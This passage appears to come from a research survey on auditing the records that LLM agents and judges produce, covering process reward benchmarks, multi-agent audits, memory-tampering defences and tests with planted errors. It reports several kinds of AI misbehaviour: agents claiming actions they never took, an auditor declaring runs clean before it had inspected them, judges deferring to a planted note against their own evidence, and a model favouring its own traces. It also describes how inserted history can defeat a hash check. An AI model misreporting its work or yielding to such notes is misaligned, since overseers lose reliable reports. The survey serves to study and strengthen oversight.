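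*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes PRMBench's overall score as the arithmetic mean of two F1 scores, one for flawed reasoning and one for correct reasoning. A model can therefore earn points without detecting any errors. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. If F1 is calculated over all steps, a model that approves every step scores about 0.92 on the correct ones and 0 on the wrong ones, so its overall score is about 46 out of 100. ProcessBench, which uses a harmonic mean, would give it 0. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model trained on continuation labels, scored 47.0 on PRMBench.

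People scored 83.8, and the best model at the time, Google's Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family scored 68.2. Excluding the category with no errors, it did best on confident false statements (78.6). It did much worse on missing conditions (60.3), where people scored 81.6. Omissions were also the flaw that crowd workers noticed least often in AI explanations. The Qwen model scored lowest on redundant steps (50.4), but this matters less for an audit of premises because redundant steps make a record longer without making it false.

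### Newer scores and agent logs

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, April 2026) compares models by their average ProcessBench scores. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored highest, at 78.3. Nikulkov's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on final answers, scored 44.9, the best result among the outcome-trained models. Because the Qwen model is also much larger, the gap between the two does not measure the value of step labels alone.

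Nikulkov's method trains a model to predict, at every point in a text, the score that the finished text will get. In one example, a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 in place of 8. The predicted score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. Nikulkov notes that the prediction reflects the expected outcome rather than the quality of the text so far. A false premise that does not harm the present answer therefore need not lower the predicted score.

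*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) also found a Qwen process reward model strongest overall and concluded that step annotations remain especially important for ProcessBench. A model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly. There is some evidence that human step labels aren't essential, though. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a model that didn't use them and beat an LLM judge by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. The LLM judge had relatively low accuracy on flawed solutions and did worse on harder ones.

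None of these is a frontier model of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest judges can now do.

Tests on agent logs have to judge actions as well as statements. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (October 2026) uses two such tests. CUARewardBench marks the key good and bad actions in runs by seven agents across ten categories of desktop software. In CUAStepBench, every step has a human label of right or wrong, so a judge can also lose points on routine steps. Tool-PRMBench, which *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) cites, tests process reward models that supervise tool-using agents.

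An audit of the records that agents pass on needs to label both each action and the text beside it, because a label for the action doesn't show whether the text is true. For example, opening the purchasing policy is a good action even if the agent then copies the limit from the wrong line.

### Bad logic behind a right answer

A judge may notice that an answer is correct and pay too little attention to the reasoning behind it, which researchers call fallacy oversight. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff measured this in October 2026 with 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions. Both answers in each pair were correct, but one was clearer. An earlier research team had used GPT-4-Turbo to replace the clearer answer's reasoning with nonsense while keeping its conclusion. A judge that preferred the clearer answer before this change should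 then switch to the other one.

Judges' verdicts also change by chance, so the researchers repeated the original question and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same verdict in 38 percent of cases after the reasoning was broken, and a different one in 3 percent when the original question was repeated, which gives 35 overlooked flaws per 100 cases.

| LLM judge | Overlooked flaws per 100, beyond chance |
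|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. These models missed between 1 and 12 of every 100 flaws. At the median, a 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much as a typed model, so a typed model could make it affordable to check every step of a long log.

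These low rates are reassuring only for glaring errors. GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to make the reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible, and in one example the price of a magazine depends on the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. The judge could also compare the flawed answer with a sound one, which an auditor of a single record cannot do. A limit of 8,000 euros in an otherwise sensible note is much harder to catch. GPT-4o's score of 1 shows that this test was already too easy for a good judge in 2024.

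Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object to counting fallacy oversight, a judge's failure to notice bad logic, as a bias. They call a judge biased if something irrelevant to quality, such as tone or length, changes its verdict. They class fallacy oversight as a judgment error instead, because the judge lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning ability. Their example is a response stating that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. Since that answer is wrong, the example doesn't quite fit the case of flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, where the answer itself could distract the judge.

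If a judge finds more flaws in the reasoning when the final answer is hidden, the answer was influencing its judgment, and the auditor should keep the answer hidden. If hiding the answer changes nothing, the auditor needs a more capable judge or better evidence.

### Auditing before the agent acts

An audit can also run before an agent acts on its reasoning or stores it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) presents SAVER, a system that does this. The paper opens with an agent that correctly answers "Animorphs" to a question about a book series. The agent had assumed without checking that a phrase in the question referred to one particular book in the series, and used that assumption to support its conclusion.

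SAVER has the model write four candidate traces, each instructed to reason differently, and selects two that differ in structure. An auditor then checks every step for six faults: a missing assumption, an unmet precondition, an unjustified inference, circular reasoning, a contradiction or an overgeneralisation. For each fault it finds, the auditor states the evidence and a test that the corrected step must pass. The model rewrites only the faulty parts, and the auditor checks the trace again, for up to ten rounds.

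In one case, the agent estimated that an arena had 3,700 seats because similar arenas have between 3,500 and 4,000. The auditor flagged the figure as unjustified, and the agent replaced it with the number in a source document.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents:

| Method | Exactly right answers, % | Traces without a detected fault, % |
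|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3 | 24.9 |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1 | 36.7 |
| SAVER without the audit | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| SAVER without the repairs | 44.0 | 33.7 |
| Full SAVER | 43.7 | 81.4 |

The audit and repairs roughly doubled the share of traces without a detected fault but did not change the accuracy of the answers. Someone who compared only the answers would have concluded that they were useless.

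However, Yuan and colleagues counted faults with the same audit procedure that SAVER uses to guide its repairs. Some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that procedure, and any fault the audit consistently misses goes uncounted for every method. Labels from independent human reviewers would have been stronger evidence. The model also audits itself, so a firmly held false belief could survive all ten rounds. The extra rounds take time and computation, which the researchers acknowledge may be excessive for simple tasks.

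### Pooling auditors

Using several auditors should reduce the risk that one bad auditor decides the result. In TRUST, a system by Huang and colleagues, computer programs check calculations and tool calls, while language models and people check steps that require judgement. Auditors see only the parts they have to check. This protects the trace from being copied, but auditors may miss a conflict between two distant steps. They submit sealed votes, so nobody can copy an earlier vote. A step passes if enough of its auditors approve it, and a weighted count of the steps decides the verdict on the trace.

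On 200 traces with known step labels, TRUST was right 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for a majority vote of language models and 67.7 percent for the best single model. When the researchers reversed a fifth of the votes to imitate corrupt auditors, TRUST fell to 63.4 percent and the majority vote to 61.4 percent. TRUST's result varied by 3.8 points, so its 2-point lead under attack is within that variation.

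The small gain from ordinary voting suggests that the models made many of the same mistakes. Individual models were right about 64 percent of the time on average, and five such auditors with independent errors would reach 75 percent by majority vote. The mathematical guarantees in *TRUST* also rely on independent errors, and five auditors that all take the approval limit from the same stored note don't meet that condition.

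A second test was less favourable to pooling. On traces written by two models, TRUST was right 34.1 percent of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B alone was right 60.9 percent of the time. But GPT-OSS-20B had written some of the traces, and its approval rate was 44.4 percentage points higher for those than for the other model's traces. A company that uses one model as both agent and auditor could see the same bias.

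Auditors also have an incentive to approve everything. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70 to 85 percent of steps in model reasoning are correct, so an auditor that approves every step without checking will still look fairly accurate. They propose mixing in steps with known errors, some obvious and some subtle. An honest auditor's approval rate should drop on the harder material, while a careless auditor's will hardly change.

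### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

Every method in this section labels only what the agent wrote. If an agent relies on the 8,000-euro limit but writes only "This order needs approval", a step-level audit can examine only that statement, which is correct. Splitting the text into steps more accurately, using a stronger judge or adding more auditors won't recover the missing premise.

This could become more common if models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. A short record with no flagged steps may then come from an agent that made no mistakes, or from one that made mistakes but didn't write them down. To find out which, an auditor has to ask the agent where the limit came from and check its answer against the policy, or change the limit in the agent's sources and run the order again.

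## Checking the record against evidence outside it

A language model can write "The limit is 8,000 euros" as fluently as "The limit is 10,000 euros", and either sentence fits the rest of the purchasing record. An auditor can check which limit is correct against the purchasing policy because the agent didn't write it.

Other statements need other evidence:

| Statement in the record | Evidence to compare it with | Error that can remain |
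|---|---|---|
| The limit is 8,000 euros. | The purchasing policy | The auditor opens last year's policy |
| The order is for 12,400 euros. | The order system's reply to the agent's query | A clerk entered the wrong amount |
| I checked the policy. | The system's log of tool calls | The agent opened the policy but misread it |
| The first agent found this limit. | The history of the memory entry | The first agent was wrong |

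The agent must not control the evidence used to check its record. If it writes its own activity log, comparing its claims with that log shows only whether the two are consistent.

### Four comparisons

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built a scoring method on such comparisons, which they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It makes four:

| Comparison | Example of a violation in purchasing |
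|---|---|
| Data the agent read and data it reported | The order is for 12,400 euros, but the agent reports 14,200 |
| Rules and the agent's statements about them | The limit is 10,000 euros, but the agent gives it as 8,000 |
| Rules and the agent's actions | The agent releases a 12,400-euro order without approval |
| Actions the agent claimed and actions it executed | The agent says it has notified the manager, but the log contains no message |

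Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. The score for a run is a product:

gated success = task success × data × rule statements × rule compliance × claimed actions × wishes × questions

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

Cao and colleagues applied the method to τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline or retail customers under a written policy. Three models attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged each run, using the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript.

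| Model | Retail success, before → after gating | Airline success, before → after gating | Successes with a violation, retail / airline, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 27 / 27 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.48 → 0.30 | 56 / 38 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 → 0.16 | 0.40 → 0.09 | 76 / 78 |

Cao and colleagues call successes that involve a violation "corrupt successes". Excluding them moved Kimi from behind Mistral to ahead of it in retail. It also made the models look much less reliable. For example, GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 percent of retail tasks, but on only 24 percent when every attempt also had to pass the extra checks.

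A run can be a corrupt success without a false premise if the agent leaves a question unanswered or takes a prohibited action. The researchers classified the errors in the airline runs by hand. False statements about rules or data made up about 35 percent of GPT-5's errors, 65 percent of Kimi's and 55 percent of Mistral's. GPT-5 also tended to promise an action once the customer had confirmed it, then never make the tool call.

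### How far to trust the violation counts

The researchers confirmed most of the judge's flags. For unnecessary or prohibited actions, they compared the agent's tool calls with the benchmark's list of expected ones and confirmed 215 of 238 flags. They checked 150 flags of other kinds by hand and confirmed 134. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt successes and agreed with it on 94 to 95 percent, depending on the model. Some false flags came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" where the policy had "non-refundable".

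All these checks started from violations that the judge had reported, so they give little evidence of how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs as well as its competitors'. If it judged its own more leniently, its lead is overstated.

The method suits the purchasing record if the auditor also treats notes between agents as statements. Cao and colleagues checked what agents told customers, but the 8,000-euro limit is in a note between agents. With this change, the 12,400-euro run would fail one of the four comparisons, because the agent obeyed the rule but misstated it.

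A faulty inference could still pass. If the agent gives the correct limit but seeks approval only because this supplier's last order needed it, the data, the rule, the action and the report of the action all match. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines behaviour, so it cannot detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour. They suggest adding the agent's reasoning traces to the log, which would take more time and tokens. The method also needs a written policy and treats trivial and serious violations alike.

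### Failures that nobody had specified

A run can pass checks written for one kind of failure and still contain another. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, examined this with five simulated workplaces, each designed to test for one failure between agents. In one workplace, several service agents can each compensate a customer up to their own limit, but their combined payments are capped. In one run, four of them paid the same customer a total of $54.99, above the $40 cap.

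An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol examined 100 runs, 44 of which contained the expected failure. It received the messages, tool results, policies and permissions, but not the labels. It also received documents that the agents could have opened but didn't, which let it distinguish ignored evidence from missing evidence.

The auditor reported a failure in all 44 runs that contained the expected failure and in 33 of the 56 runs labelled free of it. Sixteen of those 33 runs had the same problem. They came from the contract-review workplace, where the workflow repeatedly failed to track who had reviewed the contract, so the auditor flagged every run with a clean label.

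Two of the cases that Ma and colleagues describe involve false premises of the kind that later agents inherit:

- An agent with no power to change accounts closed a ticket with a list of concessions it had "granted", including a price guarantee. Another agent told the customer that they remained in place, even though a search of the account's events had just returned nothing.
- An assistant told an employee that human resources had confirmed a colleague's move to another team. The personnel record showed only the colleague's current team, and the specialist agent's reply was a meaningless fragment of data.

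Both runs had passed the tests for their workplaces, since nobody had exceeded the compensation cap or disclosed restricted information.

### How the researchers confirmed the findings

The auditor had to support each finding with exact quotations and their step numbers. A program could locate all the cited evidence for 80 of its 81 findings. When the same model had only a short prompt and wrote its findings as free text, the program could do so for 42 of 87. The required format made the findings much easier to check, but an accurate quotation may still not support the conclusion drawn from it.

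The evidence on that point is weaker. Ma and colleagues compared four findings with the original records, but they chose those cases because they were easy to trace. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, upheld all 37 findings from runs with clean labels and all 73 from two variants of the auditor. Because it never rejected a finding, its approval gives little reason to believe them.

A later round offers better support. The researchers repaired the workflows, generated 100 new runs and had the auditor search them too. The expected failures occurred in only three runs, but the auditor reported 30 other problems. The researchers checked each report against the record and classified 14 as further risks from interactions between agents, 14 as operational failures and two as leads without an established effect. They were assessing their own system, so an outside review would be more convincing.

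Runs in which the auditor reports no failures also need checking. With Grok 4.20 as the auditor, the system reported only 18 of the 44 expected failures. The auditor's tool log showed that it had issued commands to inspect the record and then declared the run clean before the results arrived. Almost all the reports were in the correct format, so the log was the only sign that the auditor had not completed the inspection.

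### Judges that follow a note instead of the evidence

A judge can also gather the right evidence and then disregard it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed an agent's run three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge assess the run three more times.

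The false note overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. A casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run still overturned about 10 percent. In one example, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as required, but failed the run because the supposed expert had failed it.

A panel of three models compared the judges' behaviour with and without the note. In 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion in its own words, then gave the note's verdict instead. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped searching early. The two Claude models reversed slightly more often in longer investigations. That may be because difficult cases take longer, but it suggests that telling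 a judge to look harder is not enough to prevent these reversals.

A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent, but it also reduced how often the note corrected Sonnet's original errors, from 30 to 12 percent. About a third of the corrections came from a better investigation, so some of what the instruction removed was useful. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, which probably made it look more effective than it would be in practice.

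A memory store that labels the purchasing record "verified success" gives an auditor a similar note, but one that favours approval. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming success did less damage than notes claiming failure. It still seems sensible to withhold the label until the judge has compared the limit with the policy and recorded a verdict. The judge could then see the label, but would have to cite new evidence to change the verdict. Brown and colleagues did not test this order.

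### Checking a stored claim against its source

Some comparisons don't need a judge. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a proposed memory entry matches the passage it cites, whereas an admission rule for shared memory may weigh how many sources support a claim or how authoritative they are. The program accepts an entry if the cited passage occurs in the source and contains all the significant words of the new value in the same order. If the policy reads "Orders above 10,000 euros need approval", the program accepts "10,000 euros" and rejects "8,000 euros".

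In a test on 12 conversation histories, the rule accepted all 60 genuine entries and rejected all 179 altered entries. A Qwen model acting as judge wrongly accepted 72 of the altered ones. However, the alterations were inserted negations, reordered words or words substituted from outside the source, which are exactly the changes the rule detects.

Other errors would pass. If the policy sets a limit of 10,000 euros for the parent company and 8,000 for a subsidiary, the rule would accept either figure for either company, as long as the cited passage contains both. It would also accept an entry that leaves out the word "not", because the remaining words are still in order. Cui and colleagues state that the check does not establish whether a source is true or whether a value belongs to the right subject. The check takes little effort and stops figures that appear nowhere in the cited source,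 but an auditor still has to read the passage.

### Finding the author of a passage

If an entry has no usable source, the auditor can look for the agent that wrote it. Normally the system's logs identify that agent, but this information is lost when someone copies the text into an email or a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which encodes the agent's identity in the wording.

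Each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely at each point in its text. An auditor who holds all the keys can score every token for how well it fits each agent, then average the scores over a moving window:

score of agent *a* at position *t* = (1/*w*) × [*x*(*t*, *a*) + … + *x*(*t* + *w* − 1, *a*)]

Here *x* is the score of a single token and *w* is the length of the window. The agent with the highest average is the likely author, and a lasting change in the scores marks the point where another agent took over.

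With four to six agents, this method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got at most 32 percent right. The keys did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and grade-school maths.

Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names helped to find the agent responsible for a failure. One diagnostic method identified that agent in 54 percent of cases when the transcript included the names, 24 percent with names recovered from the text and 4 percent without names, so recovered names are useful but a poor substitute for a log.

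The method requires agents to cooperate by using their keys, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The researchers did not address agents that suppress or forge it. The method identifies the agent that generated a passage, but not the origin of the claim in it. If the second purchasing agent repeats the first one's limit in its own recommendation, the method identifies the second agent, even though the mistake came from the first agent's note. Because the score is an average over many tokens, a lone figure such as "8,000" is too short to identify the agent that wrote it.

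### Checking whether someone changed the history

A model doesn't remember a conversation between calls. The application stores the earlier messages and sends them again each time, so anyone who can edit the store can add statements the agent never made. An added sentence such as "I have checked the policy, and the limit is 8,000 euros" would look like the agent's own finding.

In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) released a test harness that compares defences against such changes under the same conditions. The most reliable defence uses a hash, a short code calculated from a text. In practice, the code changes whenever the text does. The system calculates a hash of the conversation after every turn, stores it separately, and recalculates it before the model reads the history again. If the two codes differ, the system restores the last unaltered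 version.

This check caught all 126 altered histories with each of two models and raised no false alarms in 600 clean sessions. A correctly programmed hash should do that, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. The comparison with four older defences, which rely on wording or special prompts, is more informative. They caught about 10 percent of altered histories and flagged 35 to 50 percent of clean sessions.

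A second check compares the origin of each inserted document with a list of expected sources. It caught all 60 documents with forged origins and flagged none of the 60 genuine ones. In a small test of memory passed between agents, the hash check also caught all 40 changes, whether they occurred in transit or in the receiving agent's store.

The hash check missed all 20 changes when the attacker could also replace the stored hash, and it can't detect a false statement in the user's current question. In 120 sessions, the researchers spread a false premise over several statements that each looked harmless. None of their checks flagged these sessions, although how often the models adopted the premise varied greatly with how the statements were constructed. The protection increased the median response time by 12 to 14 percent, well above the researchers' target of 5 percent.

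A more basic limit is that a hash check can't detect an error that was already there when the text was recorded. As Giovanny and colleagues put it, "A false premise can be stored and signed correctly." If the fact-gathering agent itself wrote down 8,000 euros, the history is intact and the check will pass. A failed check would be much more informative, because it would show that the text changed after the agent wrote it.

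### Withdrawing everything that relied on a bad record

Correcting the original note does not remove copies of the false limit, like those Yang and colleagues found in other entries, or undo what agents did because of them.

Lineage makes it possible to trace these copies and actions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a memory system in which each entry has links to the entries it came from. When someone withdraws an entry, MemTX follows the links forward to everything that depended on it and treats each item according to its type:

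- It withdraws statements permanently.
- It sets summaries, profiles and shared copies aside until an agent can rebuild them from sources that are still valid.
- It logs reversible actions as needing to be undone, and irreversible ones as damage already done.

In the paper's example, a lookup tool returns a wrong result, so an agent records that an order is eligible for a refund. Withdrawing that belief sets aside the customer profile built on it and flags any refund already sent.

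In the purchasing system, withdrawing the 8,000-euro limit would have these effects:

| Item that relied on the limit | What MemTX would do | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to seek approval for the 12,400-euro order | Withdraw it | Work it out again with 10,000 euros, which gives the same result |
| Summary of the purchasing rules | Set it aside | Rebuild it from the policy |
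| Approval request for the 9,000-euro order, still open | Log it as an action to undo | Cancel the request and release the order |
| Email telling a supplier about the delay | Log it as irreversible | Send a correction |
| Another agent's note that repeats the limit without a link | Nothing | Find it by other means |

As the first row shows, a conclusion that depends on a false premise is worth reviewing but may still be correct. The system withdraws the recommendation even though the decision was right. Withdrawing it is still safer, because the recommendation's text contains the false limit.

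### How well withdrawal works

Li and colleagues used a program to explore 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system and found none in which a linked statement remained active after its source had been withdrawn. The check also exposed a fault, which they fixed.

They then replayed what the agents had stored in 24 refund scenarios and compared MemTX with eight other memory designs. Only MemTX led to no harmful refunds with any of five models. With GPT-5.5, it completed all 24 scenarios correctly, while a rival design that also withdraws dependent entries completed half and caused harm in a quarter. On a wider set of 90 cases, the same rival scored slightly higher with GPT-5.5, 77.8 percent to 75.6, but MemTX led with the other four models. The researchers wrote these cases around the faults MemTX was designed to handle, so it may do less well elsewhere.

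The main weakness is that agents fail to record some links. In one group of harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without naming the source, then acted on it. All nine designs, including MemTX, failed all of these cases with every model.

Missing links make a copy harder to trace the further it is from the original. If agents record each link independently with probability *d*, the system can trace a copy *k* steps from the original with probability *d*^*k*. With *d* = 0.9, it can trace 90 percent of direct copies but only 59 percent of copies five steps away.

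A system could instead log everything an agent had read before it wrote an entry and treat all of it as a possible source. That would miss fewer copies, but a single withdrawal could affect many entries that never used the false limit. Searching the store for "8,000" would find some unlinked copies, but not those that worded the limit differently. In one of the workplaces in *EAIR*, a search for exact strings found only 32 of the 70 leaks of restricted information that a judge had identified, because agents had reworded the rest.

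MemTxn's remedy is less selective. It saves the complete list of active entries before a risky update and restores that list after a fault, without having to know which entries changed. This works well when someone notices the fault soon. But the 8,000-euro limit might stay in the store for months, and restoring the list from before it arrived would also remove every correct entry the agents had added since. An operator could instead compare the saved list with the current one and withdraw only the entries that relied on the limit.

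Neither method works on a model that developers have already trained on the traces. Lineage can show which training sets contained the false limit. To find out whether the model learned it, the developers would have to test the model on orders between 8,000 and 10,000 euros and check its answers against the policy.

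## Measuring whether an audit works

If an audit of the purchasing store flags nothing, either the records are sound or the audit can't find their faults. To tell which, someone has to test the audit on records with known faults. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models reason about software security flaws, plants errors because nobody has ready-made labels for reasoning errors behind correct verdicts.

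### Planting known errors

A basic test has five steps:

1. Collect records in which every step is correct, as well as the answer.
2. Copy each record and change one premise, such as the approval limit from 10,000 to 8,000 euros.
3. Confirm that the answer is still correct. It is for the 12,400-euro order, but wouldn't be for one of 9,000 euros.
4. Make another copy with a harmless change, such as "EUR 10,000" for "10,000 euros".
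5. Run the audit on each version separately, without revealing which is which.

The clean originals show how often the audit flags a record for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted error. Subtracting that rate gives the paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of altered copies flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested LLM judges on runs by agents that work with simulated patient records. A run counted as clean only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter check of each step. From 193 clean runs, Ghafouri made 416 copies with one fault each and 60 with a harmless change.

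Six judges that saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56 percent of the clean runs. When a fault left the answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty copy no more often than its original. Paired discrimination rose to 0.75 when the judges saw the full run. About half of the increase came from seeing the data the record system had returned to the agent. Seeing the agent's reasoning added nothing overall, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 for values the agent had misreported.

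Most of Ghafouri's faults, such as a tenfold dose, also made the agent's action wrong, so an outcome check could catch them. The fault closest to answer-preserving corruption was skipping a laboratory check before placing a correct order. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 of those runs, while the judges flagged 95 percent of them on average.

Judges did far worse in a test on mathematics. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, examined a published metric that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. They made four altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions and gave all the versions to three judges.

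| Solutions accepted, % | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the reasoning, answer correct | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| The same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

The first row shows that V4-Flash detected nothing, even though it rejected 7 percent of the altered solutions. That percentage alone would suggest a weak audit rather than a completely ineffective one. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 seem mainly to have checked whether the reasoning matched the answer, since they were more lenient when a wrong answer appeared consistently throughout.

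The researchers did not check by hand whether later steps used each altered number, so some changes may have been trivial. The judges were also open models rather than the strongest available. Still, the whole test used only about a sixth as many judge tokens as one of the study's main comparisons, so anyone who proposes such a metric could practically run it.

### Removing accidental clues

An audit can also recognise a planted error by its form. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test on medical physics calculations, worksheets with an error were often shorter because a factor had been omitted along with its text. A rule based only on length would have caught 38 percent of the planted errors, with at most 2 percent false alarms in any group of worksheets. Running a simple rule like this on the test set first shows how much of an audit's score could come from such clues.

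People can also check the alterations. *EST-PRM* (2026) had reviewers read 200 altered solutions, and they found that 98 percent kept the original's style. Those alterations also changed the final answer, so they can't test how well a model detects flaws behind correct answers.

Some shortcuts require a specially designed control. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges detect that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They paired each faulty answer with the same answer to a question about an earlier date, when the old standard still applied. A judge that flags every old document would flag both answers. For the purchasing store, this control would pair an outdated limit with an order from the year when the limit was in force.

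The planted errors should vary in type, position and subject, because an average can hide a complete failure in one group. Three types of error, three positions and two subjects make 18 combinations. With 30 altered records for each combination, the test needs 540 records. At a detection rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points overall and about 18 points for any one combination.

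### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because testers tend to plant the faults they have thought of, which are often the ones the audit was built to catch. Changing one figure can also leave the old one elsewhere in the record, so the contradiction alone reveals the error. But planted errors can also be harder to find, because a changed digit in an otherwise sound record is easy to overlook, while a model's own mistake may appear alongside expressions of doubt or lead to further mistakes.

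In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested their own company's product, which answers questions from databases and withholds answers whose confidence scores are too low. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The product withheld 70 to 100 percent of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error. It had already withheld 33 to 42 percent of the unaltered originals, so the paired discrimination was between 0.37 and 0.65.

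On the model's natural answers, the system withheld 43.7 percent of the wrong ones and 35.7 percent of the correct ones, a difference of only 8 percentage points. These figures don't apply directly to flawed reasoning behind correct answers, because the natural errors changed the answer and another model did most of the labelling. They do show that a system can do well on planted errors and still be poor at separating wrong natural answers from correct ones.

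For a narrow task, testers can check whether planted errors resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication traces with natural mistakes and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where each trace first went wrong. Nearly all the natural mistakes appeared among the artificial ones. This check works for multiplication because the possible mistakes are limited, but nobody can list every way an agent might misread a purchasing policy.

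An audit can be tested against a sample of ordinary records that people label by hand, using the policy and without seeing the audit's flags. The sample must include records the audit passed, because reviewing only flagged records reveals false alarms but no misses.

Suppose an audit flags 500 of 10,000 records. Reviewers label 100 flagged records and find 40 corrupted, then label 400 unflagged records and find 4 corrupted. That implies about 200 corrupted records among the 500 flagged and 95 among the other 9,500, so the audit detects about 68 percent of corrupted records. However, four cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of corrupted records in the unflagged group could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.5 percent, which puts the detection rate between about 45 and 90 percent. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the flagged group.

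In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the automatic pass-or-fail check on their company's food-ordering agent with a full human review. In 100 test conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the check flagged none. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the check noted a suspected fault in 125, but the check never used those notes and flagged only crashes and violations of a few fixed rules. A test of an audit should therefore follow each planted error through to the final decision to store or reject the record.

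### What to measure

An audit that catches 80 percent of corrupted records with 20 percent false alarms is not obviously better than one that catches 60 percent with 1 percent. To compare them, the tester chooses a false-alarm rate, sets each audit's threshold to flag that share of clean records, and measures what share of corrupted records each audit catches. The threshold should be tested on different clean records from those used to set it.

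Establishing a low false-alarm rate takes many clean records. Mohammadi found no false alarms in 100 clean runs with the judge that checked every step, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6 percent. If 5 percent of runs were faulty, only 55 percent of flags would be correct at a 3.6 percent rate, compared with all of them at a rate of zero.

The audit should also flag the record for the right reason. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only when the judge identified the outdated document and the fact that another had replaced it. A more detailed test is whether the judge can find the first bad step. Mohammadi's judge identified the right step for 84 percent of the faults it detected, or 72 percent of all faults. On an older set of flawed traces that von Recum and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 found the first mistake in 64 to 92 percent of cases, depending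 on the task, and GPT-4 found it in 17 to 62 percent.

Which step contains the error can be debatable. When Mohammadi's agent stopped too early, the answer key placed the error at the last step the agent had taken, so a judge that named the missing next step was marked wrong. A false premise can also reappear in later steps. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) labels the step where the researchers inserted the fault, even if a later step shows its effect more clearly.

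### Swapping the record and rerunning the next agent

A detection rate treats every error alike, but some corrupted records do much more harm than others. A swap test measures the harm directly. The tester gives a downstream agent the same tasks twice, once with the corrupted record and once with a corrected copy:

effect of the corruption = share of wrong answers with the corrupted record − share with the corrected record

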